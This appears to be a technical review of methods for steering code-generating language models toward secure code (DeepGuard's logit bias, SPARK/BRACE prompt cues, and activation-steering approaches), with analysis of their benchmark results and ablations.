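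For example, the token `os` can lead to the unsafe `os.system` in a program that runs a command, but it can also begin a security check in a program that unpacks an archive. Sternfeld and colleagues show a secure unpacking function that calls `os.path.abspath` and `os.path.commonprefix` to make sure no file ends up outside the intended folder. DeepGuard's bias makes `os` less likely in both programs. At that token, the bias can only make the check less likely, although a large enough logit gap between `os` and the alternatives would preserve it.

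Models have the information needed to treat these tasks differently. Melo and colleagues trained probes to tell pairs of weakness types apart in vulnerable C code, and the median AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.65 for telling vulnerable code from secure code. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues, 2026) also found that different types of vulnerability form separate clusters in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, most clearly around layers 20 to 25 of 32. Both studies used code that already contained the flaw, so the type may be harder to read from a prompt, although an imported database library often identifies an SQL task. DeepGuard reduces the hidden states to one number. A version with a separate table for each weakness type could use more of the information in them, but each table would be based on fewer than 803 pairs.

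### The directory listing

Huang and colleagues illustrate the method with the directory listing task described earlier. The original model wrote:

```python
cmd = f'ls {dirname}'
output = subprocess.check_output(cmd, shell=True)
return output
```

DeepGuard wrote:

```python
return subprocess.check_output(['ls', dirname])
```

They plot how the bias changes the probability of individual tokens. The `f` that starts an f-string becomes less likely, while `subprocess` and the closing square bracket become more likely. The KL divergence between the probabilities with and without the bias is 0.1389, which they take as evidence that the bias barely disturbs the model.

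A small divergence can still reverse a decision. If the model has only two options and the bias lowers the first from 60% to 34%, the KL divergence is also about 0.14. At a temperature of 0.1, that shift would change the model's choice almost every time. A divergence of 0.14 is therefore compatible with a bias that leaves most tokens alone and reverses a close choice, as a security bias should.

It is less clear from the example which token made the difference. Both programs use `subprocess`, so raising its probability doesn't explain why only one of them is secure. The second program also comes from a model that has had security training, so the bias may be only part of the reason it is secure. The programs also differ before the command string. The first starts with `cmd` and the second with `return`, which has the highest possible score in the token prior. If the bias did change the outcome,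 it may have done so by favouring `return` as well as by penalising the f-string.

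## Can a bias be taken from the model itself, without training?

DeepGuard needs training on 803 pairs of programs before it can apply a bias. SPARK (Xu and colleagues, first version June 2026) instead gets its bias from an unmodified model by comparing the model's hidden states for safe and unsafe code. It also adds a cue to the prompt, a short text naming the CWEs most relevant to the task. In the paper's tests, nearly all of SPARK's effect came from this cue.

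### Turning a difference in hidden states into a bias

A model computes its logits by multiplying the last layer's hidden state by an output matrix, W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. SPARK uses the same matrix to build its bias:

1. Run the model on finished snippets of safe and unsafe code, and record the last-layer hidden state at the final token of each snippet.
2. Subtract the average for the unsafe snippets from the average for the safe ones.
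3. Divide the result by its length to get a direction, d, of length one.
4. Compute b = Wd, which gives one number for each token.
5. Add b to the logits at every step and pick the token with the highest total.

This requires labelled examples but changes no weights. A token's bias is positive if its row in W points partly in the same direction as d. The list therefore reflects what the model has learned about each token, whereas DeepGuard's token prior reflects only counts from a small training set.

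SPARK's weak point is that it reads the hidden states at the end of a finished snippet, where the model is predicting what comes after the code, such as a blank line or an end marker. The difference between safe and unsafe snippets at that position may be little help in choosing a token in the middle of a program.

The bias may also be very small. Each token's bias is the length of its row in W multiplied by the cosine of the angle between that row and d. CodeLlama-7B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, and in a space that size the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically about 1/64. For a row of length one, this gives a bias of about 0.016, which changes the odds of a token by less than 2%. Tokens closely related to d would get a larger bias. Xu and colleagues don't report how large the biases are, and their formula has no coefficient for adjusting the strength. SPARK uses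 greedy decoding, so a bias smaller than the gap between the top two logits doesn't change which token is chosen.

### The cue does nearly all the work

Xu and colleagues tested each part of SPARK separately on CyberNative, a public set of programming questions, each with a safe and an unsafe answer. A small judge model, which is about 84% accurate on generated Python code, classified each program as safe or unsafe.

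The bias alone had almost no effect. With CodeLlama-7B, the safe share went from 2.1% to 1.4% in C++ and from 40.8% to 45.1% in Java. With Llama-3-8B in C++, it stayed at 4.9%. These percentages match whole numbers of programs out of the 142 test questions per language, so CodeLlama's drop in C++ is one program and its rise in Java is six.

The cue alone raised CodeLlama-7B's safe share in C++ from 2.1% to 71.1%. Adding the bias raised it to 81.0%, a gain of 14 programs. Greedy decoding could explain why the bias helped here when it had no benefit on its own. If the cue brings the logits of secure and insecure tokens close together, even a small bias can change which one is chosen. Over 18 combinations of model and language, however, the bias added only about 0.9 percentage points on average to what the cue achieved, and it added nothing in the six with Gemma models.

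CyberNative is also an unusually hard test for a bias, because some of its questions ask for insecure code. One C++ task tells the model to use `strcpy`, which doesn't check lengths, to copy a long string into an array of 10 characters. A model that follows instructions will give `strcpy` nearly all the probability, so a small bias can't change its choice. When given a cue about buffer overflows, however, one model used `strncpy` despite the instruction and limited the copy to the size of the array.

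### From SPARK to BRACE

In their revised paper, Xu and colleagues call the method BRACE. It no longer modifies logits and relies entirely on the prompt cue, so it also works with commercial models that accept only text.

BRACE first asks a separate model, Gemma-4-31B in the main tests, which weaknesses could arise in the task. It discards any answer that isn't a valid CWE number and looks up the rest in the official catalogue. It then appends their names, descriptions and recommended defences to the prompt, along with an instruction to keep the program working as requested.

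On CyberNative, four open models wrote safe code 91.2% of the time with BRACE, averaged over C++, Java and Python, compared with 33.9% when the prompt simply asked for secure code. Six commercial models rose from 84.3% to 95.4%. Two further tests indicate why the cue works:

- **Irrelevant weaknesses help little.** When Xu and colleagues replaced the selected CWEs with random ones, the open models' average fell to 44.2%.
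- **Names are almost enough.** A cue with only the numbers and names of the CWEs, without any descriptions or defences, reached 88.0%.

The models therefore seem able to avoid these weaknesses when told which ones to look for. The safe share peaked with three to five CWEs on the list, and with 100 it fell below 40% in C++.

On CWEval, a set of 119 tasks with tests for both function and security, BRACE raised the average share of tasks solved correctly and securely from 49.7% to 69.6%. Simply asking for secure code gave 61.9%. A task counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts passes both kinds of test, so these figures are higher than sec-pass@1 would be.

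A cue can also make a model's code worse. BRACE left the average score on HumanEval's ordinary Python tasks almost unchanged, at 79.9% compared with 79.7%, but the smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, lost 4.9 points. Yan and Yao found much larger losses when they gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of pitfalls for each of five weakness types. The share of correct programs fell for all five. On tasks involving unsafe deserialization, the share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.7% to 11.8%, but the share of correct ones also fell, from 58.8% to 15.7%.

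### A vector at the last layer is a logit bias

SPARK's bias is a special case of activation steering, a technique that adds a vector to a model's hidden states while it generates text. Usually the vector is the average hidden state for examples of the desired behaviour minus the average for examples of the opposite. If h is the last layer's hidden state, v the steering vector and α its strength, the logits become

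W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv.

The first term is the model's ordinary logits. The second is a logit bias, a fixed list with one number per token. With v = d and α = 1, it equals SPARK's bias.

Many models rescale the last hidden state before they multiply it by W, which complicates this slightly. Suppose the model divides h by its root mean square, r(h), and W includes any fixed weights from this step. If z stands for the ordinary logits, steering changes them to

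(r(h)/r(h + αv)) z + (α/r(h + αv)) Wv.

The first factor is the same for every token, so it acts like a small change in temperature. The second makes the bias stronger or weaker depending on the text, but never changes which tokens it favours. DeepGuard's bias has the same limitation, since the prompt sets only its strength.

A vector added at an earlier layer can raise a token's logit in one program and lower it in another, because the remaining layers process h + αv together with the rest of the text. For example, it could in principle make `os` less likely before a shell command and more likely before a check on a file path, which no fixed bias can do. The vector also changes the keys and values that later layers store in the cache, so it affects later tokens through the cache as well as through the generated text.

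Adding a vector to one of Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states takes almost the same compute as adding a logit bias. It requires 4,096 additions per token, which is negligible for a model with eight billion parameters and fewer than a logit bias needs to cover the whole vocabulary.

### One vector in the middle of the model

Wendlinger and colleagues tested a vector of this kind in a method called SCS-Code. To build it, they showed a model two versions of a Python program, labelled A and B, and asked it to choose one. They set the model's answer to the secure version and recorded the hidden states, then did the same with the insecure version. The vector is the difference between the two, averaged over 50 pairs. The secure version was labelled A in about half the pairs, so that the vector would represent security rather than the choice of letter.

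They then added the vector at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B in turn and checked whether the model changed its answers. The vector had a strong effect at layers 13 to 15 of 32, but almost none at early or late layers.

The test shows how a mid-layer vector differs from a logit bias, but it is unfair to late layers. A fixed logit bias can only make the model favour one letter, A or B. Each letter marks the secure program about half the time, so the bias would gain about as many secure answers as it lost. The vector at layer 14 can shift the model towards the secure program, and the later layers can turn that shift into the correct letter. The weak effect at late layers therefore doesn't show that a logit bias would fail when the secure choice depends on particular tokens, such as `subprocess`.

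Wendlinger and colleagues also measured how the vector affects generated code, using all 91 CodeGuard+ prompts. They added the vector at one layer, usually 12 or 13, for both the prompt and the generated tokens. As a check, they ran the models with the vector subtracted. The table gives sec-pass@1.

| Model | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 31.6% | 33.0% | 34.9% |
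| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.6% | 49.7% | 52.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.1% | 44.2% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 47.3% | 52.8% | 60.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 42.9% | 42.1% | 48.2% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 42.2% | 45.5% | 46.4% |

Adding the vector helped all six models, by an average of 4.0 percentage points, though StarCoder2's gain is within the margin of error. Subtracting it hurt four of the six. We would expect both changes if the vector represents security, but the two exceptions suggest that it also captures other things. For Llama-3.1-8B, most of the gain came from producing more programs that worked. The share of working programs that were secure rose only from 61.5% to 61.9%.

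The same Python vector also helped in other languages. On CWEval, which covers five languages, it raised sec-pass@1 by 1.1 to 3.3 points in the four models tested, from low starting scores of 13.6% to 19.0%.

Making the vector two or three times as strong led to fewer working programs. In early experiments, the model also repeated tokens, and preventing this often required a higher sampling temperature. Wendlinger and colleagues used a temperature of 0.4, while DeepGuard's default is 0.1.

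### Switching the correction on and off

A vector that acts on every token also disturbs code that has no security problem. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, tried to avoid this by steering only when the model seems about to write something vulnerable. They trained a linear probe and derived a correction vector for each of the nine weakness types in SVEN's dataset. At every token, the software runs all the probes on the hidden state and adds the vector for each weakness they flag. The vectors also fade exponentially as the answer grows, so they act mainly near the start.

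Yu and colleagues got the best results at the model's last block, where adding a vector has nearly the same effect as a logit bias. Their method therefore resembles nine separate biases, each with its own switch, whereas DeepGuard has only one.

They measured security with CodeQL on SVEN's test scenarios, and programming ability separately on HumanEval. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one way of deriving the vectors gave these results:

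| Version | Secure programs | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Full method | 84.3% | 82.0% |
| Always on, no probes | 81.7% | 77.0% |
| Probes, but no fading | 85.8% | 69.6% |

The probes improved both scores. When the correction did not fade, the programs were slightly more secure, but the model solved far fewer ordinary tasks. Any method that applies a correction at constant strength throughout an answer, as DeepGuard does, could have the same problem, although DeepGuard's correction may be small enough to avoid it.

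The gains may not come mainly from the security content of the vectors. When Yu and colleagues subtracted the vectors, without probes, to make the code less secure, the secure share instead rose to 80.4%, nearly the same as the 81.7% they got by adding the vectors without probes. They suggest that vectors for different weaknesses may partly cancel out, which could explain why subtracting them did no harm, but not why it helped. Other ways of deriving the vectors gave results closer to what would be expected, with secure shares of 75.5% and 75.9% after subtraction for two of them.

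The benefit also depended on the model. The best version raised the 7B model's secure share by 8.9 points, but the best gains for the 3B and 14B models were only 1.2 and 0.7 points. SVEN's test set has only 18 scenarios, so a gain of 8.9 points is equivalent to fewer than two scenarios.

### Steering for security and correctness separately

Yan and Yao found that most of the attention heads from which a probe can read security do not drive it, which affects where a vector should be added. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding vectors at the heads with the best probes reduced the share of vulnerable programs on cross-site scripting tasks by 2.0 percentage points. Adding them at the heads that most influenced the model's preference for secure code reduced it by 37.3 points.

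The second approach often made the code less correct, so Yan and Yao added another set of vectors. They built these from pairs of secure programs, one correct and one incorrect, and applied them at the heads that mattered most for correctness. The table compares the combined method, DuoSteer, with a single vector added to a whole layer. Each cell gives the share of vulnerable programs, followed by the share of correct ones.

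| Weakness | No steering | One vector at one layer | DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9% / 72.9% | 28.6% / 70.0% | 30.0% / 61.4% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% / 90.2% | 23.5% / 74.5% | 3.9% / 82.3% |
| Code injection | 51.0% / 25.5% | 51.0% / 25.5% | 37.2% / 27.5% |
| Improper certificate checks | 5.9% / 41.2% | 2.0% / 56.9% | 7.8% / 60.8% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7% / 58.8% | 39.2% / 70.6% | 0.0% / 94.1% |

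DuoSteer eliminated the vulnerabilities that CodeQL could detect in the deserialization tasks, but had little effect on path traversal. Yan and Yao link this difference to the repairs in their training pairs. Most deserialization repairs replace one dangerous function with a safe one. The path traversal repairs follow no clear pattern, so their average may not point in a useful direction.

The test of a single vector for certificate checks is the closest of these to a fixed logit bias, because Yan and Yao added the vector at the final layer. Out of 51 programs, the vector reduced the number of vulnerable ones from three to one and increased the number of correct ones from 21 to 29. The change in security is too small to be good evidence that the vector helps, and the model had little room to improve because only three programs were vulnerable without it.

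The best results for each weakness are also somewhat optimistic, because Yan and Yao chose the steering strength and the number of heads on the same 51 to 70 tasks they report scores for. When they chose these settings on separate data, DuoSteer still beat the unsteered model on four of the five weaknesses. A language model judged whether the code was correct. Cross-site scripting tasks also had unit tests, and there DuoSteer lowered both the judged correctness rate and the unit-test pass rate by 7.9 points.

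Steering and prompting seem to change the model in different ways. Yan and Yao found that their list of pitfalls shifted the hidden states almost at right angles to the security vectors. Combining the list with steering worked better than the list alone for three of the five weaknesses, most clearly for deserialization. SPARK's bias and cue could complement each other in a similar way, but there is little evidence for this, and the main example is CodeLlama-7B in C++.

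### Can one direction cover many repairs?

In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) studied whether one steering vector works for many kinds of repair. They built 48,000 pairs of programs that use cryptographic functions. The two programs in each pair differ in only one decision, such as whether to use the broken hash function SHA-1 or the stronger SHA-256, or whether to use a random key or one written into the code. The pairs cover ten kinds of misuse in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python.

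Repairs of different misuses pointed in different directions in the hidden states of five models. The average cosine between them was only 0.10 to 0.13 within the same language, compared with 0.61 to 0.69 between repairs of the same misuse in different languages. Still, when Lu and colleagues extracted one shared direction per model from part of the data, between 89% and 98% of the remaining repairs pointed at least slightly the same way.

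The method, called CrypSteer, then added this direction at a middle layer while the models wrote new programs. Each model wrote 6,000 programs per condition. A program counted as valid if it parsed or compiled and contained the required function calls, which is a weaker requirement than passing functional tests.

| Model | Secure, unsteered | Secure, steered | Secure and valid, unsteered | Secure and valid, steered |
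|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.1% | 77.1% | 47.5% | 57.2% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 46.3% | 56.7% | 21.3% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.2% | 67.0% | 44.8% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64.2% | 69.5% | 50.6% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 61.9% | 68.7% | 55.8% | 60.9% |

Subtracting the direction made the code less secure in all five models, with Llama falling to 33.2%. This result is much clearer than those in the studies by Wendlinger, Yu and their colleagues, perhaps because the pairs are so closely matched.

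Lu and colleagues also built a separate vector for each of the 40 combinations of misuse and language, but in every model the shared direction produced more programs that were both secure and valid. The shared direction still raised the secure share by 4.5 to 13.4 points when they rebuilt it without any examples of the language and misuse being tested.

One table of token scores may not be enough for a logit bias, because the secure choice varies by task. It might be SHA-256 instead of SHA-1 in one task and a 2,048-bit key instead of a 1,024-bit one in another. A logit bias has to favour the right tokens directly in each case, whereas with a vector added in the middle of the model, the later layers can determine which tokens to favour. Lu and colleagues didn't test their direction as a logit bias, so how much of the gain depends on those layers is unknown.

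The strength of the vector still matters. Lu and colleagues set the strength to the typical distance between a program's hidden state and the average hidden state across all programs. Doubling it made fewer programs valid, and in four of the five models it also reduced the share that were both secure and valid.

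## How much security does the bias add, and what does it do to ordinary code?

DeepGuard made all five models that Huang and colleagues tested more likely to write code that is both correct and secure, raising the average rate (sec-pass@1) from 63.8% to 74.8%. DeepGuard changes the model's weights as well as adding a bias, but on the one model where they tested the two separately, the gain disappeared without the bias. The same bias made models worse at ordinary programming tasks.

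### DeepGuard against five other methods

Huang and colleagues compared DeepGuard with the original models and five other methods. The simplest adds a security instruction to the prompt. SVEN and SafeCoder both rely on training, but only SafeCoder retrains the model itself, on secure and vulnerable code. CoSec uses a small second model trained on security to help generate code. The fifth method is Fu and colleagues' constrained decoding, which Huang and colleagues call CodeGuard+, the same name as the benchmark.

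The table gives sec-pass@1 on the main test, with 100 samples per scenario at a temperature of 0.1. It uses short names for the models, such as Qwen 3B for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B.

| Method | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | DeepSeek 1.3B | DeepSeek 6.7B | Seed 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.6% | 61.9% | 57.0% | 68.8% | 61.8% | 63.8% |
| Security instruction | 62.3% | 70.2% | 58.5% | 64.6% | 74.5% | 66.0% |
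| SVEN | 70.5% | 61.1% | 61.0% | 68.1% | 74.2% | 67.0% |
| SafeCoder | 52.7% | 67.4% | 52.2% | 58.1% | 74.8% | 61.0% |
| CoSec | 63.1% | 64.1% | 59.2% | 62.2% | 62.8% | 62.3% |
| Constrained decoding | 71.2% | 70.3% | 76.5% | 75.8% | 63.8% | 71.5% |
| DeepGuard | 80.8% | 73.4% | 68.8% | 70.4% | 80.7% | 74.8% |

DeepGuard's gain over the original models came from more secure code. The average share of programs that worked hardly changed, from 86.0% to 85.2%, while the share of working programs that were secure rose from 74.2% to 87.8%.

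The paper's headline result is that DeepGuard improves on SVEN by an average of 11.9%. This is a relative figure, calculated by dividing each model's gain by its SVEN score and averaging the results for the five models. In percentage points, the average gain is 7.8, equivalent to about one and a third of the 17 scenarios, and the gains range from 2.3 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B to 12.2 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Compared with the original models, DeepGuard gained 19.0 points on Seed-Coder-8B but only 1.6 on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B.

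Constrained decoding had a higher sec@1_pass than DeepGuard on both DeepSeek models, scoring 92.9% against 84.9% on the smaller model and 86.6% against 79.5% on the larger one. SafeCoder also beat DeepGuard on the larger model, with 84.6%. These results, from Huang and colleagues' own table, contradict their statement that DeepGuard has the best sec@1_pass on all five models they tested.

Constrained decoding has an advantage in this comparison because people write its constraints by hand for each prompt. For a task that risks an out-of-bounds write, for example, Fu and colleagues require the program to check the array index. The constraints therefore supply part of the secure answer, while DeepGuard has only the prompt. This makes DeepGuard's lead on the other three models more impressive.

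The security instruction worked surprisingly well on some models but was unreliable. On Seed-Coder-8B, it achieved two thirds of DeepGuard's gain without any training, but it lowered the score by 7.3 points on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and by 4.2 points on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B.

SafeCoder's average is low mostly because of programs that didn't work. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison, and SafeCoder did far better.

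### Switching the bias off

Huang and colleagues tested which parts of DeepGuard matter by removing or replacing them one at a time on Seed-Coder-8B (an ablation). The table shows their results as numbers of programs out of 1,700, converted from their percentages.

| Version | Correct and secure | Correct but insecure | Incorrect | sec-pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,050 | 393 | 257 | 61.76% |
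| Trained weights, no bias | 1,045 | 396 | 259 | 61.47% |
| Trained weights, static bias | 1,137 | 267 | 296 | 66.88% |
| Trained weights, random token scores | 1,038 | 155 | 507 | 61.06% |
| Full DeepGuard | 1,372 | 100 | 228 | 80.71% |

The trained weights alone gave no improvement on this test. Adding the bias to them produced 327 more programs that were both correct and secure, mostly because far fewer of the working programs were insecure.

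Security training can help this model, since SVEN reached 74.2% on it. DeepGuard's training may achieve less because the KL loss keeps the model close to the original. When Huang and colleagues removed that loss but kept the bias, 98.5% of the working programs were secure. But only 74.1% of programs worked, so sec-pass@1 fell to 73.0%.

The weights could still have contributed in a way this test can't detect. Training might have brought the logits of secure and insecure tokens close enough for a small bias to reverse the choice, even if training alone didn't change it. In that case, the bias would work only because of the training.

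Another ablation makes this less likely. Huang and colleagues trained a version without the generation loss, which trains the model to write the secure programs. The KL loss still pulled its predictions towards those of the original model, so this training should have done little to make it better at writing secure code. With the bias on, it still reached 78.7%, only two points below full DeepGuard. The bias's effect therefore seems to depend little on the retrained weights.

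This evidence is indirect, because the security loss also changes the model, and the KL loss applies only to the secure training programs. Huang and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would add the bias to the original weights. They also ran these ablations only on Seed-Coder-8B, the model that gained most from DeepGuard, so we don't know how much the bias contributes on the other four.

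The bias probably helps the model add missing checks as well as avoid unsafe functions. In one C task, the original model allocated memory for a record and wrote to it immediately. DeepGuard's program first checked whether the allocation had failed, using `if`, `NULL` and `return`, which all score at or near the maximum in the token prior.

Another example shows that some improvements may have little to do with security. The task was to greet a visitor by name on a web page, inside an HTML paragraph. Both programs made the name safe to display, but the original model left out the paragraph tags, which DeepGuard included, and failed the unit test. The published token scores don't explain why a security bias would add a paragraph tag.

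### Does the strength need to depend on the prompt?

The static bias uses the same token scores as full DeepGuard but always multiplies them by 0.5. It reached 66.9%, compared with 61.5% without a bias and 80.7% for the full method. Huang and colleagues attribute the full method's 13.8-point advantage over the static bias to adjusting the bias strength for each prompt.

But they tried no other constant and don't report the multipliers DeepGuard used on the test prompts. If most prompts scored about 0.2, their multipliers would be about 0.8, making the bias 60% stronger than the static one. DeepGuard might then do better simply because its bias is stronger.

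At low temperature, a stronger bias can reverse the model's usual choice. Suppose the model prefers `os` to `subprocess` by 2.2 to 1 at temperature 1. Their scores in the token prior differ by 1.20, so a multiplier of 0.5 favors `subprocess` by 0.60 and a multiplier of 0.8 favors it by 0.96. At a temperature of 0.1, the model would choose `os` 87% of the time with the weaker bias and 15% of the time with the stronger one. Each scenario is worth almost six points, so two or three such reversals at decisive points would be enough to produce the whole 13.8-point difference.

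Some evidence supports adjusting the strength. Full DeepGuard wrote more programs that worked, and more that were secure, than the static version did. A stronger constant bias should usually break more programs, so using a strong bias only where necessary could explain both improvements. But with 17 scenarios, a better constant could also happen to improve both.

The benchmark also can't show the benefit of reducing the bias for harmless prompts, because every prompt in it comes from a task chosen for its potential to lead to a vulnerability.

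A fair comparison would require trying a range of constants on the six scenarios Huang and colleagues set aside for development, then running the best one on the test scenarios. Researchers working on related methods tune the strength. Yan and Yao tried five strengths, from 1 to 10 standard deviations of the hidden states they modified. Wang and colleagues, who steer a model by adding and subtracting changes to its weights, tried seven. The best strength differed between models, and high strengths produced fewer working programs.

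Two further ablations test the analyzer, which sets the strength, but neither settles the question. Sec-pass@1 was 73.8% when the analyzer read only the last layer, 80.2% with two layers, 80.7% with four and 81.6% with six. The large gain from one layer to two could come from a more informative prompt score. But a differently trained analyzer may also give higher or lower scores on average, which would change the strength for every prompt.

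The other ablation removed the security loss, so the analyzer never learned to tell secure from vulnerable code. The share of working programs fell to 64.9%, and sec-pass@1 fell to 59.1%. Huang and colleagues attribute the drops to "noisy steering" caused by the untrained analyzer's unreliable scores.

This explanation seems incomplete. The prompt's score affects only the strength of the bias. An untrained analyzer would probably give middling scores, which would make the bias about as strong as the static one. With the static bias, 82.6% of the programs still worked. Either some prompts received a much stronger bias that broke the programs, or removing the security loss also damaged the model's weights. Running this version with the bias off would show which happened.

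### Random scores can look secure

When Huang and colleagues also tried replacing the token prior with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, sec-pass@1 was 61.1%, about the same as without a bias. The learned scores are therefore much better than arbitrary ones.

But the random scores raised sec@1_pass from 72.5% to 87.0%, well above the 81.0% that the learned scores achieved with a static bias. In effect, the random bias removed insecure programs from the calculation by breaking them. Compared with no bias, the number of correct and secure programs barely changed, from 1,045 to 1,038, while correct but insecure programs fell from 396 to 155 and incorrect programs almost doubled.

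Random numbers contain no information about security, so the damage probably fell mostly on insecure programs by chance. At a temperature of 0.1, the 100 samples for a scenario are often nearly identical, so two or three broken scenarios could account for the whole change. Another set of random numbers might break secure programs instead. Repeating the test with many sets would show how much sec@1_pass varies by chance, but the paper gives only one result.

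Even small random scores were enough to break the programs. DeepGuard divides the token scores by the largest one. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the largest random number would typically be about 4.5, so after the division two thirds of the scores would lie between −0.22 and 0.22. Many of the strongest learned scores are several times larger. The learned scores probably do less harm because most are close to zero and barely affect the choice between ordinary tokens, while random scores affect every choice.

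### The harm to ordinary code

A learned bias can also break ordinary programs. Huang and colleagues tested three models on HumanEval, whose tasks are unrelated to security. The table shows the share of tasks solved on the first attempt and, in the last two columns, within 25 attempts.

| Model | Original, pass@1 | Bias off, pass@1 | Bias on, pass@1 | Bias off, pass@25 | Bias on, pass@25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
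| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 52.4% | 62.4% | 56.0% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 34.8% | 29.4% | 24.5% | 38.3% | 31.6% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 77.4% | 79.6% | 72.1% | 86.3% | 81.0% |

The bias lowered pass@1 by 4.9 to 7.5 points, or 8 to 12 of the 164 tasks. Even with 25 attempts per task, the models' solve rate was still 5.3 to 7.2 points lower with the bias, which suggests that the bias makes them very unlikely to find some solutions. This is plausible because every attempt uses the same bias.

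Huang and colleagues conclude that the harm comes mainly from the bias rather than the training. That is true of Seed-Coder-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which both improved with training alone. Qwen improved enough that it still beat the original model with the bias on. But DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B lost 5.4 points from training and another 4.9 from the bias, so training did slightly more harm.

The token prior penalises `str`, `.join`, `format` and `None`, which are all common in harmless Python, so the bias could cause errors in ordinary code. For example, a function that turns a list of numbers into one line of text would normally use `str` and `.join`. The bias also favours `return`, which could end a function too early when the model gives similar probabilities to returning a result and writing another step. The paper doesn't list the tasks that failed, so these causes remain untested.

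The harm also shows a weakness in the prompt's score. A safe prompt should score close to 1, which would almost remove the bias, but HumanEval prompts evidently scored lower. The analyzer was trained only to compare the two programs in a pair, so nothing in its training required a high score for code unrelated to security. Adding ordinary programs to the training set, with a target score of 1, might reduce the problem.

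### Deciding when to use the bias

Huang and colleagues reply that users can switch the bias off when correctness matters more, because the trained weights work without it. On Seed-Coder-8B, however, switching it off removes the entire security gain. The option is useful only if a person or program can identify which tasks need the bias.

For this model, the bias adds 19.2 correct and secure programs per 100 risky tasks and loses 7.5 correct programs per 100 ordinary tasks. If a correct and secure program for a risky task counts as much as a correct program for an ordinary one, leaving the bias on all the time does more good than harm only when more than roughly 28% of tasks are risky.

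Suppose instead that 10% of tasks are risky and a detector flags 80% of them. In 1,000 tasks, the bias would add about 15 correct and secure programs. The detector could wrongly flag up to 23% of the ordinary tasks before the losses cancelled this gain. A vulnerability that reaches users can do far more harm than a bug that tests catch, so many developers would accept more false alarms than this.

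Recognising a risky task should be easier than predicting whether the model will write a vulnerability. A prompt that imports a database library or reads a visitor's request looks different from one that asks for a sorted list. A developer could also choose whether to use the bias for each project, for example turning it on for a web server but not for a statistics script.

Switching the bias on for the whole answer still affects harmless lines in a risky program. *CoGate* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead decides at every token whether a small security model can influence the main model's output. The small model has influence only when its confidence, measured by either the probability of its top choice or the entropy of its predictions, exceeds a threshold. Below that threshold, its suggestion may be little better than noise, so the main model's predictions alone determine the token.

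DeepGuard has no second model whose confidence could determine when to apply the bias. It could apply the bias only where the main model is uncertain, as the watermarking method SWEET does, but this would help little at a temperature of 0.1. At that setting, the bias already changes the output only where the leading tokens have nearly equal probabilities, so the errors on ordinary tasks must come from those same places. A rule for switching the bias on needs to detect whether the choice of token affects security. Yu and colleagues try to detect this with probes run at every token, and a correction controlled by the probes did less harm on HumanEval than one that was always on.

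### Why did SPARK's bias do almost nothing?

All of DeepGuard's gain on Seed-Coder-8B comes from its bias, but Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, found almost no benefit from their bias without the accompanying prompt cue. The results differ even though both methods add a fixed list of numbers to the logits at every step.

The most likely explanation is the size of the bias. DeepGuard scales its token scores so that the largest is 1, while SPARK's biases may typically be only a few hundredths. A bias that small would leave nearly every token choice unchanged. Consistent with this, SPARK's bias alone changed the number of safe programs from Llama-3-8B by only one out of 426 across the three languages.

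SPARK's results on ordinary code also suggest that its bias isn't strong enough to reverse many security choices. A bias that strong would probably have reversed some choices in ordinary code too, as DeepGuard's did. With both the cue and the bias, the average HumanEval score of five models changed by only 0.1 points. A sixth model, CodeLlama-7B, did clearly worse, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the cue.

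The direction of SPARK's bias may also be wrong. Xu and colleagues found that asking for secure code moves the model's last hidden state along their safe direction, and that the cue moves it further. This doesn't show that pushing the model along that direction produces secure code. Similarly, Yan and Yao could read security from certain attention heads, but those heads mostly didn't control it.

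Another reason for doubt is that SPARK takes its direction from the end of the model, where hidden states for secure and insecure answers may not be clearly separated. Using programs from the same dataset as SPARK, Wendlinger and colleagues found a clear separation in Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15 of 32, but not at layers 5 or 25. They examined only one dimension of the hidden states, so later layers may contain the information in other dimensions. DeepGuard avoids the problem because its token scores don't come from hidden states.

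DeepGuard's trained weights could matter if the training makes the model easier to steer, but the version without the generation loss suggests that they aren't the main reason. When Xu and colleagues applied SPARK to models that had already had security training, the code became safer on average. They added the cue and the bias together, though, so the result doesn't show the effect of the bias alone.

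The benchmark probably explains part of the difference. DeepGuard's prompts are unfinished programs, often with the necessary libraries already imported, so a few tokens can decide whether the result is secure. In SPARK's test, the model has to write whole programs, and the prompt sometimes names an unsafe function. Still, the bias didn't change the share of Java tasks for which Llama-3-8B wrote safe code. That share was already about 40% without the bias, which suggests that the safe and unsafe options were sometimes close in probability.

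The scoring also differs. Xu and colleagues used a trained judge because CodeQL classified only 50.2% of their dataset's labelled programs correctly, about as well as guessing, so using DeepGuard's scanner on SPARK's tasks would not make the two results comparable.

Decoding probably explains little. SPARK can sample from the biased probabilities, but the algorithm that Xu and colleagues write out takes the token with the highest total. DeepGuard does nearly the same at a temperature of 0.1.

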